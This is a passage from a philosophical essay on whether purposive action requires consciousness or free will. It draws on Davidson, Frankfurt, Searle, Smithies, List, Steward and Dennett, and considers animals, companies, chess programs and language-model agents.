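A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues was more favourable. Across 133 studies of words as triggers for behaviour, it found a small average effect, about a third of a standard deviation, and little sign that journals' preference for positive results explained it. However, an average over many different experiments does not show that any particular result is reliable. It is reasonable to think that words sometimes influence behaviour while doubting the original puzzle results.

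Even if those results were sound, they would show less than "unconscious goal pursuit" suggests. The students could read the words, knew they were doing a puzzle, and were presumably already trying to do it well. At most, they didn't notice why they were trying harder.

### What the human cases borrow

Together, these cases make it plausible that a person can carry out a particular piece of guided behaviour without being able to report what guides it. They don't show that something that had never been conscious could act for a purpose, because all these people had conscious lives to draw on.

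In some of these cases, the behaviour depends on an intention the person had at the time. TN meant to walk down the corridor, DF meant to post the card, and GY was trying to answer the experimenter's question. In others, it depends on old habits. Sergeant F., who gave a perfect performance of three songs during one spell, had once worked as a singer. Parks was awake when he learned to drive. Semler's example of routine driving has the same limitation, since the driver once had to pay attention to the clutch. Consciousness might be necessary for learning such skills even if it isn't necessary for using them.

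This objection implies only that the human cases can't rule out that learning requires consciousness. It is less convincing for the frog with the severed cord, which presumably never had to practise wiping off acid. But that frog once had a working brain too, and wiping off acid is much simpler than writing to a general.

### Creatures that may never have felt anything

A better test would be an animal or simple organism that acts purposefully and has never felt anything. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with no neurons. In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues placed food at both ends of a maze, and the mould withdrew from the dead ends and connected the food by the shortest route. Box jellyfish have neurons but no central brain. In 2023, Jan Bielecki and colleagues put some in a tank whose walls had grey bars that looked like distant mangrove roots. The jellyfish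 bumped into the walls at first, but within minutes they learned to turn away in time.

Box jellyfish can learn to avoid obstacles. If they feel nothing, this learning doesn't draw on any past or present conscious experience. Most people would probably accept that they feel nothing, and would say the same of slime moulds and of bacteria, which some philosophers count as agents. But the psychologist Arthur Reber argues that even single cells are sentient. His view is unusual, and nobody has a test that would refute it.

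Insects would be a more impressive example because they do more, but they are also more likely to feel something. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that the insect brain combines information about the animal's body and surroundings in much the same way as the vertebrate midbrain, and that this may be enough for basic experience. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which many scientists and philosophers signed in 2024, says there is a realistic possibility that insects are conscious. But Humphrey thinks that probably only mammals and birds have feelings.

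A bee can't tell us whether it feels anything, so researchers have to judge from its behaviour or its brain. If they treat flexible, goal-directed behaviour as a sign of feeling, then the more clearly an animal acts for a purpose, the weaker it is as an example of purpose without feeling. If they rely on the brain instead, they need to know which structures feeling requires. Much of the evidence for that comes from people with brain damage, including blindsight patients, whose experiences are also disputed.

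## Arguments that acting for a purpose requires consciousness

Nobody can ask a bee what it feels, so some philosophers try to settle by argument what experiments on animals leave open. In general form, their argument is:

1. To act is to do something because of one's beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. Only a phenomenally conscious being can have beliefs, desires and intentions.
3. So a being that feels nothing doesn't act. It only behaves.

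If this is right and the clay servant feels nothing, it caused the flood in the cellar as a burst pipe might have, without acting for a purpose.

Some writers rely on the first premise without mentioning feeling. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out that philosophers commonly explain actions by the agent's mental states, and that AI agents are not known to have any in the traditional sense. It says this suggests that they lack the basic characteristics of genuine agency. But this doesn't establish that AI agents have no mental states, and someone could accept the whole passage and still think that an unfeeling machine might one day have beliefs, unless they also accepted the second premise.

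### Reasons, guidance and the spider

The usual source for the first premise is a 1963 essay in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A *primary reason* for an action combines a pro attitude toward actions of a certain kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. A man who turns left at a fork to get to Katmandu favours actions that will get him there and believes that turning left is one of them.

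Davidson's main argument is that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not because of that reason. The man might want to get to Katmandu and know that the left road leads there, yet turn left only because a lorry is blocking the right one. Davidson thinks that in the ordinary case the reason also *causes* the action. His opponents held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling. Davidson replies that the driver could have had a reason to raise his arm without that being why he raised it.

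Davidson explains action without mentioning feeling. His pro attitudes include passing fancies and urges, such as a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, but also economic prejudices and social conventions. Some of these states come with strong feelings and others apparently with none, so his theory doesn't by itself imply that an unfeeling being cannot act.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that the first premise is too demanding anyway. A spider that walks across a table is doing something, unlike a spider whose legs move because someone is pulling them with threads. *Mind and Reality*, a course of lectures, sets out his argument in steps:

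1. Some of a spider's movements are things it does, and others merely happen to it.
2. Human movements divide in the same way.
3. A spider has no intentions and doesn't deliberate.
4. So whatever makes the difference for spiders, it isn't intention.
5. So it isn't intention for humans either.

Frankfurt's alternative is guidance. A spider guides its legs if it is ready to correct them when they go off course, whether or not it has a reason for going anywhere. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks philosophers should stop trying to repair causal theories like Davidson's and start from control. This explains why the climber whose own thoughts loosen his grip on the rope doesn't let go intentionally, since his belief and desire caused his hand to open but he wasn't controlling it.

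One can challenge steps 2 and 3. *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders, may take a detour to reach a dangerous one from behind, which looks a little like planning. Human movements may also divide in more than one way. *questions about intentional action* (2009) points out that a theory might try to explain either movements the agent guides or actions the agent performs self-consciously and deliberately, and that spiders seem capable only of guided movements. Davidson uses "action" for what someone does intentionally, so he could agree with Frankfurt about the spider's legs and deny only that the spider acts in Davidson's own sense.

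If Frankfurt is right, a modest kind of agency needs no reasons. It might still need experience, because his example is a spider, and spiders may feel something. When a person's pupils widen in the dark, a mechanism in the person adjusts them and the person does nothing. A defender of consciousness can suggest that the spider's experience of walking makes its corrections its own, rather than those of a mechanism inside it. But experience alone cannot do this, since we feel our hiccups and don't guide them.

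### Searle's connection principle

Beliefs and desires are *about* things. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a term that covers far more than acting intentionally. In 1990 the philosopher John Searle proposed the connection principle, which holds that attributing an unconscious intentional state to something implies that the state is in principle accessible to consciousness. A woman who is fast asleep still believes that her barrel is empty, and Searle can count this as a belief because she could think it consciously. On his view, a clay servant that could never be conscious would have no beliefs about barrels or anything else.

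Searle argues from the fact that we always think of a thing in one way rather than another. A man may want water without wanting H2O, although any glass that satisfies the first desire would satisfy the second. Searle thinks no description of the man's behaviour or neurons can fully capture this difference, so it must depend on how things seem to him. Defenders of phenomenal theories of intentionality similarly argue that causes and effects alone leave what a mental state is about radically indeterminate, and that felt experience makes it determinate.

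The same problem arises for the clay servant. Each trip adds water to the barrel and takes it from the well, so the servant might want either to fill the barrel or to lower the water in the well by that amount. One could test this by putting a tub of rainwater beside the barrel and seeing whether the servant uses it, since rainwater would fill the barrel without lowering the well water. But no experiment can distinguish between two aims that would always lead to the same behaviour.

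This isn't enough to establish Searle's conclusion. If the servant would act the same way under either of two descriptions of its aim, we may have to say that the aim is somewhat indeterminate, but the servant can still have one. Similarly, a thirsty woman who asks for "something cold" may have no preference between juice and beer, but she is still asking for something.

The principle excludes zombies only if "consciousness" means felt experience. Block's *Consciousness and accessibility* states the principle as the claim that unconscious mental states must be in principle accessible to consciousness. Block later distinguished felt experience from availability for reasoning and report, and a zombie's states could meet the condition in the second sense.

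Smithies (2012) raises a different objection in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, although he also thinks that belief requires consciousness. Psychologists explain a great deal by representations that never become conscious, such as the rules of grammar that Noam Chomsky thinks every speaker follows without being able to state. Another example comes from an illusion that makes a coin look bigger or smaller than it is. According to Goodale and Milner's theory of two visual pathways, people misjudge the coin's size but still open their fingers to the right width when they reach for it. Something in the brain represents the size correctly, and it cannot get its content from the person's experience, because the experience is wrong.

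Searle's defenders can say that such "representations" are only a useful metaphor. Smithies replies that we should believe in whatever our best theories need. He admits that nobody has yet explained in purely causal terms how a state comes to be about one thing rather than another, and that this is a serious problem for his view. But he concludes that zombies can have states that are about things and that explain what zombies do.

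### Reasoning without experience

Smithies then gives his own argument, which is about rationality. We can ask whether a belief is reasonable, but it makes no sense to ask whether the visual system is reasonable when it computes the shape of a cup from light on the retina. He thinks this is because beliefs, unlike states inside the visual system, can give rise to conscious judgements with the same content. A being that never feels anything makes no conscious judgements in his sense, so it has no beliefs.

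The main rival explanation is that beliefs combine freely with one another, while states in the visual or language system are cut off from the rest of the mind. Smithies tests it with an example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Stich. Suppose a woman believes that if a certain rule of grammar is correct, then Chomsky is mistaken. Her language system uses that rule without her knowing. She is under no rational pressure to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Now suppose the rule does combine with her beliefs, and she finds herself drawing that conclusion although the rule never comes to mind. Smithies thinks she would be irrational to draw it, and he concludes that free combination isn't enough for belief.

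Smithies is probably right about the woman, but she cannot say what she is reasoning from, so she lacks both access to the rule and any experience of judging that it is correct. Either lack could explain why her inference seems irrational. Block found that arguments from blindsight confuse the same two lacks. A zombie would have access to the rule, since it could write the rule on a blackboard, defend it, and withdraw it if somebody produced a counterexample. Smithies insists that no amount of extra functioning would turn a state like the woman's into a belief, but his example does not support that claim for a subject who has access to the rule.

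Mărășoiu (2016) agrees with Smithies that beliefs must be available to introspection but gives a different reason: we are responsible for what we believe. If that reason is correct, the argument may bear more on responsibility than on purpose.

David Chalmers suspects that much of this dispute is about the word "belief". He suggests removing any reference to consciousness from the concept and calling what remains "pseudobelief", which he thinks could explain most of what belief explains. A clay servant with the pseudobelief that there is water in the well would go to the well. Smithies accepts that there are several useful concepts of belief and claims only that the one tied to rationality involves consciousness. This claim is reasonable, but the servant's pseudobelief would still fully explain its trips to the well.

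### Knowing what you are doing

Elizabeth Anscombe links intentional action to awareness. In *Intention* (1957), she describes intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. She says the question does not apply if the person can truthfully answer, "I wasn't aware I was doing that." She also holds that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. A woman filling a barrel can say that she is filling it without looking at her hands, but she may have to look to find out that she is also splashing the cat.

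Anscombe illustrates this special knowledge with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his record. But if the man's list says "butter", the mistake is in what he bought, not in the list. An agent's knowledge of what she is doing works like the shopping list.

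The clay servant may not meet this condition, since nothing in the story suggests that it knows what it is doing. But a robot that moves its arm by following a stored plan could come close. It can report its next movement from the plan without pointing a camera at the arm. If the arm then misses the bucket, the error is in the movement, not the plan. The plan is something like the man's shopping list. Nothing in this description refers to experience, so Anscombe's condition seems closer to access consciousness.

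Some of her successors would say that the robot's plan is a poor substitute. *Über das Problem des Handelns* (2013) criticises theories that divide an action into an inner and an outer part joined by a causal link. It objects that they treat the agent's own standpoint as a separate ingredient, when it should be integral to the action. This may well be a good objection to Davidson, but it does not show that a standpoint must involve feeling. Anyone using it to support the second premise would have to show that as well.

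### Belief and intention by their roles

Semler replies to the second premise by asking what makes a state a belief, a desire or an intention. She considers three popular theories of belief. On the first, a belief is an inner representation of something as true; on the second, having a belief means behaving in the right patterns; and on the third, it means having a state with the right causes and effects. None of the three requires experience. List likewise follows a long tradition in which a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state of affairs to be brought about, or ranks several of them.

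These definitions have drawbacks. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), some versions of the theory based only on patterns of behaviour might imply that thermometers have beliefs and desires. Other theories of belief give experience a role. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to have enough of a cluster of dispositions, some of which are dispositions to feel things. On his view, a zombie with all the other dispositions is an in-between case, and there may be no definite answer to whether it believes anything.

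Semler gives the example of Ambre, who intends to raise her arm and raises it. Her arm may feel heavy, but intending to raise it needn't feel like anything. If intending is having a plan, as the philosopher Michael Bratman argued, it has more to do with working out means to an end than with feeling. This seems right, since someone who intends to visit her sister in March still has that intention while she is thinking about something else.

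However, Ambre and the woman in the meeting are both conscious. In an earlier version of the argument, in the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) makes the next step explicit: once we see that *some* beliefs, desires and intentions involve no consciousness, we can imagine a being that has only those. This doesn't follow automatically, because unconscious beliefs might depend on conscious ones elsewhere in the same mind.

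Semler's best answer is to ask what the felt states are supposed to lend. Smithies says that it is a disposition to judge consciously, but a zombie's dispositions to assert, infer and reconsider seem to do the same work. For belief and intention, I think it is fair to say that the burden is on those who want to add feeling. (Semler doesn't think that this makes current AI systems agents. In the thesis she argues that they don't act intentionally, because they lack mental states.)

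### Wanting something for its own sake

Desire is more difficult for Semler. Her example is Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Thea need not feel anything about the marker to want it. But she wants it only as a means, and a defender of consciousness can say that she must eventually want something for its own sake, and that this requires feeling.

Thea wants to write on the board because she wants to share her knowledge. Semler thinks the desire to share knowledge has no felt character either, perhaps because it is so abstract. Thea's ultimate aim might be a feeling of fulfilment, but Semler says it is unclear whether fulfilment requires consciousness, whether Thea will ever reach it, and whether it is any part of her desire, since she isn't feeling fulfilled while she looks for a marker. Semler also objects to theories that identify desire with a kind of pleasure,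 because if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire.

These points are effective against anyone who thinks that a desire is a feeling the person has at the time. They are less effective against Smithies and Weiss, who think, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, that to desire something is, in part, to be *disposed* to feel attracted to it or averse to going without it. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely on the shelf, but nobody can explain fragility without mentioning breaking. Likewise, Thea can want to share her knowledge even when she feels nothing about it. If she is like most teachers, she would be pleased if a student understood her and dismayed if nobody did.

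Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, offers Semler some help. Shaw doubts that how attraction feels explains its importance for action, and looks to its function instead. For example, Thea's attraction to teaching might keep the students in her thoughts and make her weigh their confusion heavily. An unfelt state could do that too. But human psychology gives this suggestion only limited support. *Pleasure and Desire* claims that pleasure and displeasure influence nearly all our decisions, but also that many philosophers wrongly equate desires of this kind with goals. If so, people may have goals that are not themselves feelings, but we have little experience of anyone pursuing goals uninfluenced by pleasure or displeasure.

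One could also worry that an ultimate desire without feeling would be no different from the setting on a thermostat. Suppose the clay servant wants water in the barrel for its own sake, but feels nothing whether the barrel is full or empty. It may seem that the servant doesn't *want* the water and is merely set to fetch it. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* describes an agent called Artemis who isn't just driven by her impulses, because she can evaluate her desires and identify with some while rejecting others. If she can do this without feeling, then reflection, rather than feeling, separates her from the thermostat. She would presumably have to judge her desires by standards that she doesn't derive from any further desire, but people have to do that too.

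*AI Wellbeing* considers it conceivable that an agent could be moved to act out of duty without any pleasure. This seems plausible to me as a claim about what can move an agent. Smithies and Weiss could accept it too, because their main claim is about which desires *give us reasons*. They might grant that the servant's state moves it to the well but deny that it gives the servant any reason to go. For Davidson, a reason need only explain why someone acted and justify the act in the thin sense that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for it. The man with a yen for paint acts intentionally if he drinks it, even if the yen is not a good reason to drink it.

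Semler doesn't show that a being that has never felt anything could want something for its own sake. Her opponents rule this out only by assuming that a state which merely steers behaviour isn't a desire.

### What the zombie case can prove

Semler often appeals to the philosophical zombie. Smithies sets out the corresponding argument about thought, in order to reject it:

1. We can conceive of a being that functions just like a person and feels nothing.
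2. We cannot conceive of such a being without beliefs and reasoning.
3. So we can conceive of a being that has beliefs and reasons but feels nothing.

Smithies accepts the first step and denies the second, because he doesn't think functioning like a believer is enough to be one. Kirk, in *Zombies and Consciousness*, denies the first and claims to have an argument that zombies are inconceivable. Readers who already think belief is a matter of function will accept the second step, and those who agree with Smithies won't, so the zombie example doesn't settle the disagreement. *Equal Rights for Zombies?* finds the same standoff over responsibility. One side argues that phenomenal consciousness doesn't matter because it makes no difference, and the other argues that it must make a difference because it matters.

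Conceiving of something is also weaker evidence of its possibility than it seems. The mathematicians who tried to square the circle could easily imagine someone succeeding, but the task was impossible for reasons they hadn't yet discovered. There might be similar undiscovered reasons why nothing could function like a human being without feeling anything. Even if zombies are possible under some laws of nature, they may be impossible under ours.

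The zombie thought experiment also doesn't provide evidence that we would behave the same way if we stopped feeling. *Are Zombies Logically Possible?* notes that a zombie's lack of consciousness has no direct implications for how it moves. Philosophers get a zombie that moves like us by adding other assumptions, such as that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. These assumptions may be true, but the thought experiment doesn't establish them.

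The case for zombies is most convincing when they recognise a face or follow a map. *Emotion and the function of consciousness* (1996) argues that the case becomes absurd for emotions, because our concept of an emotion does not separate how it feels from how it motivates us. If a zombie runs from a bear, some people will say that it runs because it is afraid, and others that it cannot be afraid of anything and is only running. Even if the second group is right and the zombie lacks fear, its running is still directed at getting away from the bear.

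The zombie case can test whether the second premise is true by definition. If someone describes a zombie that goes to the shop because it wants milk, and we don't find the description contradictory, then "want" probably doesn't just mean "want with feeling". *AI Wellbeing* similarly argues that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were phenomenally conscious. A critic might say that we would be assuming they were conscious, as we do with one another. But astronomers who received a detailed trade proposal from the aliens would ask what they wanted without waiting for a theory of alien experience.

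### Companies that act

Companies, unlike zombies and aliens, are real, and they seem to act. A company can buy a rival, break a promise or change its plans when prices rise. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a company has conscious experiences of its own, beyond those of the people who work there.

Christian List and Philip Pettit, who have written widely on group agents, show why "the company decided" is not always short for "the directors decided". Suppose three directors of a water company have to decide whether to replace a pump. Each thinks they should replace it only if the old pump is failing, a new one is affordable and the supplier is reliable. The directors vote on the three questions separately, and the company acts on the results.

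| | Old pump failing? | New pump affordable? | Supplier reliable? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | yes | yes | no | don't buy |
| Second director | yes | no | yes | don't buy |
| Third director | no | yes | yes | don't buy |
| The company | yes | yes | yes | buy |

Suppose a company buys a pump that every director thought it should not buy. Its reasons make sense together, but no one at the company holds all of them. On the standard account of action, it is natural to say that the company bought the pump because of what the company itself believed and wanted.

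As Semler notes, though, a company's members are conscious, and a defender of the second premise can say that the company's agency comes from their consciousness. Each director read the engineer's report and understood the question before voting. Semler wants to allow for agents that contain no consciousness at all, so she doesn't rest her argument on companies.

We could imagine replacing the directors one at a time with unfeeling clay clerks who read the same reports and cast the same votes. The company would keep buying pumps. If we think it stopped acting when the last human director left, we must believe that her experience contributed something that her vote did not. If we think it still acts, we already accept that unfeeling things can act together. So our view of the company depends on what we think about the clerks.

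The company's purchase of the pump does count against one version of the second premise, on which an agent must have experiences *of its own*. The company has none, even if its directors do. A defender of that version must deny that the company really acted, and then explain who bought the pump for the reasons in the bottom row.

### How far each argument reaches

The table lists what an unfeeling being would lack if each argument succeeded, and what it could still have.

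| Argument | What an unfeeling being would lack | What it could still have |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's connection principle | beliefs, desires and all other states that are about something | purposive behaviour, if this needs no representations |
| Smithies on rationality | beliefs, and so action for reasons that it can assess | representations that guide what it does |
| Smithies and Weiss on desire | desires that give it reasons | states that move it toward a goal |
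| Anscombe on knowledge of action | intentional action, but only if knowing what one is doing must involve feeling | guided movement, like the spider's |

All four arguments are about intentional action, and only Searle's could also apply to simpler purposive behaviour. A torpedo that corrects its course by the sound of a ship may need no representations in his sense. But a woman searching a shed for a bucket that isn't there seems to need some representation of the bucket. If Searle is right, an unfeeling servant could walk round a handcart in its way but couldn't look for a missing bucket. That is hard to believe, because a servant that goes through the shed shelf by shelf and stops when it finds a bucket is doing everything we normally mean by looking for one.

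Moral agency requires acting for reasons, so any argument that rules out intentional action also rules out moral agency. The reverse does not hold, since someone could grant that a servant poured the water intentionally and still think that it isn't to blame for the flooded cellar because it can't feel.

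## Arguments that acting for a purpose requires free will

Even if the clay servant could want the barrel full without feeling anything, someone may still deny that it acted, because it had no choice. The order, the clay and the layout of the yard determined every step, so on this view the servant put water in the cellar only in the sense that a gutter might.

Helen Steward and Christian List both accept that anything that acts could have done otherwise, but they reach opposite conclusions about machines. Steward thinks that nothing acts unless events could go another way at that moment, so a machine whose program and surroundings fix all its movements is not an agent. List thinks that when we explain something as an intentional agent, we already credit it with options, so a machine that really acts for reasons comes close to having free will. Much of their disagreement is about what "could"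 means.

### Settling a question

Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that people in a deterministic world would not be acting, whereas many philosophers think they would act much as we do, only without free will. She counts cows, spiders and perhaps earthworms as agents, and she counts absent-mindedly scratching one's head as an action. *AJP Book Note* adds that determinism would also rule out the higher kinds of freedom, which interest most writers on free will, since only agents can have them.

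Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, reconstructs her main argument roughly as follows:

1. Whenever an agent acts, something is up to it.
2. Something is up to an agent only if the agent settles a question by acting, such as whether its arm goes up now.
3. Nobody can settle a question at a given time if something earlier has already settled it.
4. If determinism is true, the distant past settled every question.
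5. So if determinism is true, nothing acts.

For Steward, a question is open as long as it could still turn out either way, and an event settles it by making one of the answers impossible. If pushing the first of four dominoes in a row already makes it certain that the fourth will fall, the third domino settles nothing when it falls. In a deterministic world, our actions would likewise settle nothing when we performed them, because earlier events would already have made the outcome certain.

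Steward is confident that animals act, as when a cow scratches itself on a post, so she concludes that determinism is false. Because this is a claim about physics, she devotes a chapter to whether a philosophical argument could establish it.

On Steward's view, a clay servant doesn't settle which way it goes round a handcart if its clay and surroundings already determine that it will go left. Adding chance wouldn't help much. Suppose its maker hides a radioactive atom in its head, and the servant goes left if the atom decays in the next second and right if it doesn't. Steward allows that an undetermined event such as a decay can settle a question, but here the atom, rather than the servant, settles which way the servant goes. She thinks animal agents have "two-way" powers to do something or refrain from it, which simpler things lack. Her argument doesn't rule out making a thing with such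 a power, but a random number generator would not supply it.

Clarke objects to the third step because "settle" has several ordinary meanings. He imagines reading about the Kennedy assassination until he makes up his mind whether Oswald acted alone. At that moment, he settles what he believes. If determinism is true, conditions at the beginning of the world also settled what he would come to believe, but this is a different kind of settling, because his mind was not yet made up. Similarly, when he tells a student that her choice of courses is up to her, he means that the handbook neither requires nor forbids them, and he isn't taking a position on physics.

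This seems a fair objection. In Clarke's ordinary sense of "settle", the clay servant may settle which side to pass on if it takes in where the cart is and picks a side. To exclude the servant, Steward needs a reason to think that acting requires her stricter kind of settling. She told Clarke at a meeting in 2014 that a later part of the book gives one, but he couldn't find it. Beebee (2014) also thinks that the case for incompatibility needs to be stronger, in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*.

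Steward also objects to mechanistic accounts of action. According to a review in Philosophy Now, she thinks that if our reasons are just brain states that cause other brain states, this account leaves out the agent. Many people think the same about a machine when they look inside it and find only parts pushing parts. *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013) accepts her attack on the causal theory of action but rejects her conclusion about determinism, because an agent could be more than a chain of inner states even if its actions were determined. An artificial servant could then move itself, as a whole, in a world with only one possible future.

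### Could the program have castled?

In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, Christopher Taylor and Dennett (2010) argue that people believe free will conflicts with determinism because they are confused about possibility and causation. (This is not the Taylor who attacked the 1943 definition of purpose.) They use chess programs as examples because computers are "marvels of determinism" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*). Even a computer's random number generator produces the same digits each time the machine restarts.

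Suppose a chess program leaves its king in the centre and loses, and we want to know whether it could have castled. If we replay the game with the same random digits and the same opposing moves, the program will leave its king in the centre every time. Dennett calls this the narrow method of judging what was possible, because it considers only worlds exactly like ours up to the moment of the move. He recommends a broader method that also considers worlds with small differences. If we change a few of the random digits, perhaps the program castles in a third of the games.

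By contrast, a program whose author forgot to include castling will never castle, however many digits we change. Anyone choosing between the two programs would want to know this, but the narrow method doesn't show it, because it implies that neither program could have castled. The rules don't distinguish the programs either, since castling was legal for both.

Dennett uses the broad method to argue that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable. His example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. A single rule sets each cell's next state according to how many of its neighbours are on. Enthusiasts have designed patterns that survive in this world, such as "eaters", which destroy other patterns that run into them and then repair themselves. Dennett argues that because some patterns avoid harm, some harm is avoidable, and so not everything in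 a deterministic world is inevitable.

In *Determinism and Inevitability*, Steward (2006) replies that the harm a pattern avoids never happens, and nobody thinks that things that never happen are inevitable. Dennett could say instead that the harm *could* have happened, but this is true only on the broad method. On the narrow method, everything that does happen is still inevitable. Steward adds that when we worry about our freedom, we want to know what we could have done in the actual situation, not in a slightly different one.

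Steward's own account of "could" is surprisingly favourable to the chess program. The philosopher J. L. Austin missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. Dennett would check this by looking at similar possible worlds, but Steward thinks Austin was talking about our own. He had the ability to hole the putt even though he missed, because he was a good golfer on form, the putt was short and there was little wind. By the same reasoning, the program could have castled, because it had the ability to recognise castling as a move, compare it with others and carry it out throughout the game it lost.

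Steward would presumably deny that the program is an agent, but she can't do so on the grounds that it lacked these ordinary abilities. Clarke notes that Steward accepts that a person can have a working capacity to decide, and in that sense could have decided otherwise, even if determinism is true. She must claim that action also requires an alternative that is still open at the moment of acting.

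### From explanation to options

List starts from how we explain what agents do. When a political scientist explains a vote, she assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, evaluated them in light of his goals, and chose one on that basis. Without the first assumption, this kind of explanation would not work. Similarly, if we say that the clay servant went left round the handcart *because* left was shorter, we imply that it could have gone right.

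This covers two of his conditions for free will, intentional agency and alternative possibilities. The remaining condition is causal control, which means that the agent's mental states make the difference to what it does. Two things must be true:

1. If the agent did not have that mental state, it would not perform the action.
2. If it had that mental state in other, similar circumstances, it would perform the action then too.

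List gives the example of raising his arm to vote yes in a committee. He wouldn't have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and with that intention he would have raised it even if he had been sitting in another chair. The intention is a better candidate for the cause than the exact pattern of activity in his neurons, because a slightly different pattern could have realised the same intention and raised his arm.

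List uses Dennett's intentional stance as a test for agency, but he doesn't think passing the test makes something an agent. If we can't explain a system well without treating it as a chooser, that is evidence that it really is one, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but not the ability itself.

Some compatibilists deny that free will requires alternatives. Dennett gives the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when told to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett thought Luther acted freely although he had no alternative. List replies that Luther had an alternative but could not take it without abandoning his values.

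Because List requires alternatives, he has to explain how a deterministic program can have any. He answers that possibility depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose the servant wants to reach the well, sees the handcart, and has no preference for either side. Call this state *M*. Many arrangements of clay particles would count as *M*, including two that we can call *m*₁ and *m*₂:

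*m*₁ → the servant goes left
*m*₂ → the servant goes right

If the clay is in arrangement *m*₁, only one thing can happen next, but knowing only that the servant is in state *M* leaves both outcomes possible. List thinks the possibilities at the level of *M* are the ones relevant to free will, because a description of particles doesn't include agents or their choices.

But the same is true of a coin. If we say only that someone tossed it, it could land either way, even if the exact force of the throw fixed the result. List would point out that the coin has no free will because it isn't an agent. A critic can still say that the servant was in fact in *m*₁, and that "it could have gone right" only reflects how much detail we left out. List has to answer that none of the missing detail matters to choice.

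Another difficulty arises when the servant has a reason to go left. If *M* includes wanting the shortest route and knowing that it is on the left, perhaps every arrangement that counts as *M* leads left. List considers a similar case. He prefers not to drink alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still has a choice. This is surely right, but the two levels don't explain it, because even at the higher level his preferences may leave only one drink he could order. To explain why wine was an option for him, List has to rely on his claim that we can't explain a choice without assuming options.

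*Free will is real* tries to repair this part of the theory. It keeps List's idea that agents can act otherwise but aims to describe this ability in empirical terms, without appealing to possibilities or separating the physical level so sharply from the agent's level.

List's conditions for free will don't include feeling, so by his definition even a philosophical zombie could have free will. List admits this would change if somebody showed that intentional agency requires consciousness. He also distinguishes free will from the experience of having it. A zombie might have free will without experiencing it, and a person who experiences having free will might be mistaken.

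### Four made things on List's conditions

The thermostat passes both tests for control. It wouldn't switch the boiler on if its setting were lower, and it would switch the boiler on again at the same setting on another equally cold day. We can also describe it as a chooser that "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to heat it. But List would not credit it with free will, because he attributes free will only where treating a system as a chooser explains its behavior clearly better, and the bending of a metal strip already explains what the thermostat does perfectly well.

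List gives the same verdict on a simple chess computer. We can describe it as considering its legal moves and picking the best, or as following a fixed rule from each position to the next. It isn't obvious that the second description avoids choice. There are far too many positions to write the rule out as a list, and if the only practical way to state it is "pick the move with the highest value", the description still includes choosing. List mentions this problem in a footnote. He also says that if a system is so complex that explaining it without referring to intentions is infeasible in practice, we have good reason to treat it as a chooser. A strong modern chess program may well be that complex, so his verdict may hold only for simple chess computers.

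If the clay servant has any intentions at all, it passes the control tests for pouring. It would not pour without the intention to put water in the barrel, and with that intention it would also pour on a wet day. It has some alternatives, since it could pass the handcart on either side, but nothing in the story shows that stopping was one of them. If the clay contains only the rule "at barrel, tip bucket", the rule explains the pouring without any mention of choice. If the servant compares routes, remembers where it left the bucket and finds a new well when the old one runs dry, we would have more reason to treat it as a chooser, though its order might still leave it no choice about whether to fetch water.

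Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies List's three conditions to agents that combine a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, with memory, planning and a means of carrying out plans. His examples are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and an imaginary killer drone called Spitenik. He argues that we can explain their behaviour only by assuming that they have goals, face alternatives and are guided by their intentions. He concludes that they have "functional free will". Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* presents this conclusion as a reason for developers to know more moral philosophy.

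Martela contrasts functional free will with "physical" free will, in which an agent's intentions would alter chains of physical causes. He doesn't claim that Voyager has physical free will or is conscious. List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but would drop the label, because "functional free will" may sound like an inferior version of the real thing, whereas List thinks free will exists only at the level of agents. On his view, people don't have physical free will either, and they don't lack anything as a result.

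List doesn't claim that any existing AI system has free will, and the control tests show why someone might hesitate to say that one does. Suppose a woman tells an agent to book the cheapest train to Prague. For the first test, she could ask for the fastest train instead and see whether the booking changes. For the second, she could keep the goal and change something irrelevant, such as the wording of her request. If the agent then books an expensive train, its goal was not reliably controlling what it did. Voyager's success at Minecraft doesn't show how an agent would do on tests like these.

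Such agents also wait for someone to give them a task, which may seem to disqualify them as agents. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is only dormant. The comparison answers the objection about waiting, but an animal wakes with its own aims, whereas the booking agent gets its aim from the woman.

| | Do we need to treat it as a chooser? | What alternatives would it have? | Do its goals control what it does? |
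|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | on or off | yes, if a setting counts as a goal |
| Chess program | not a simple one; perhaps a strong one | the moves it compares | yes, if its scoring of moves counts as a goal |
| Clay servant | depends on what is in the clay | which side of the cart to pass | yes for pouring, if it has goals |
| Language-model agent | yes, according to Martela | the plans it compares | only if irrelevant changes don't divert it |

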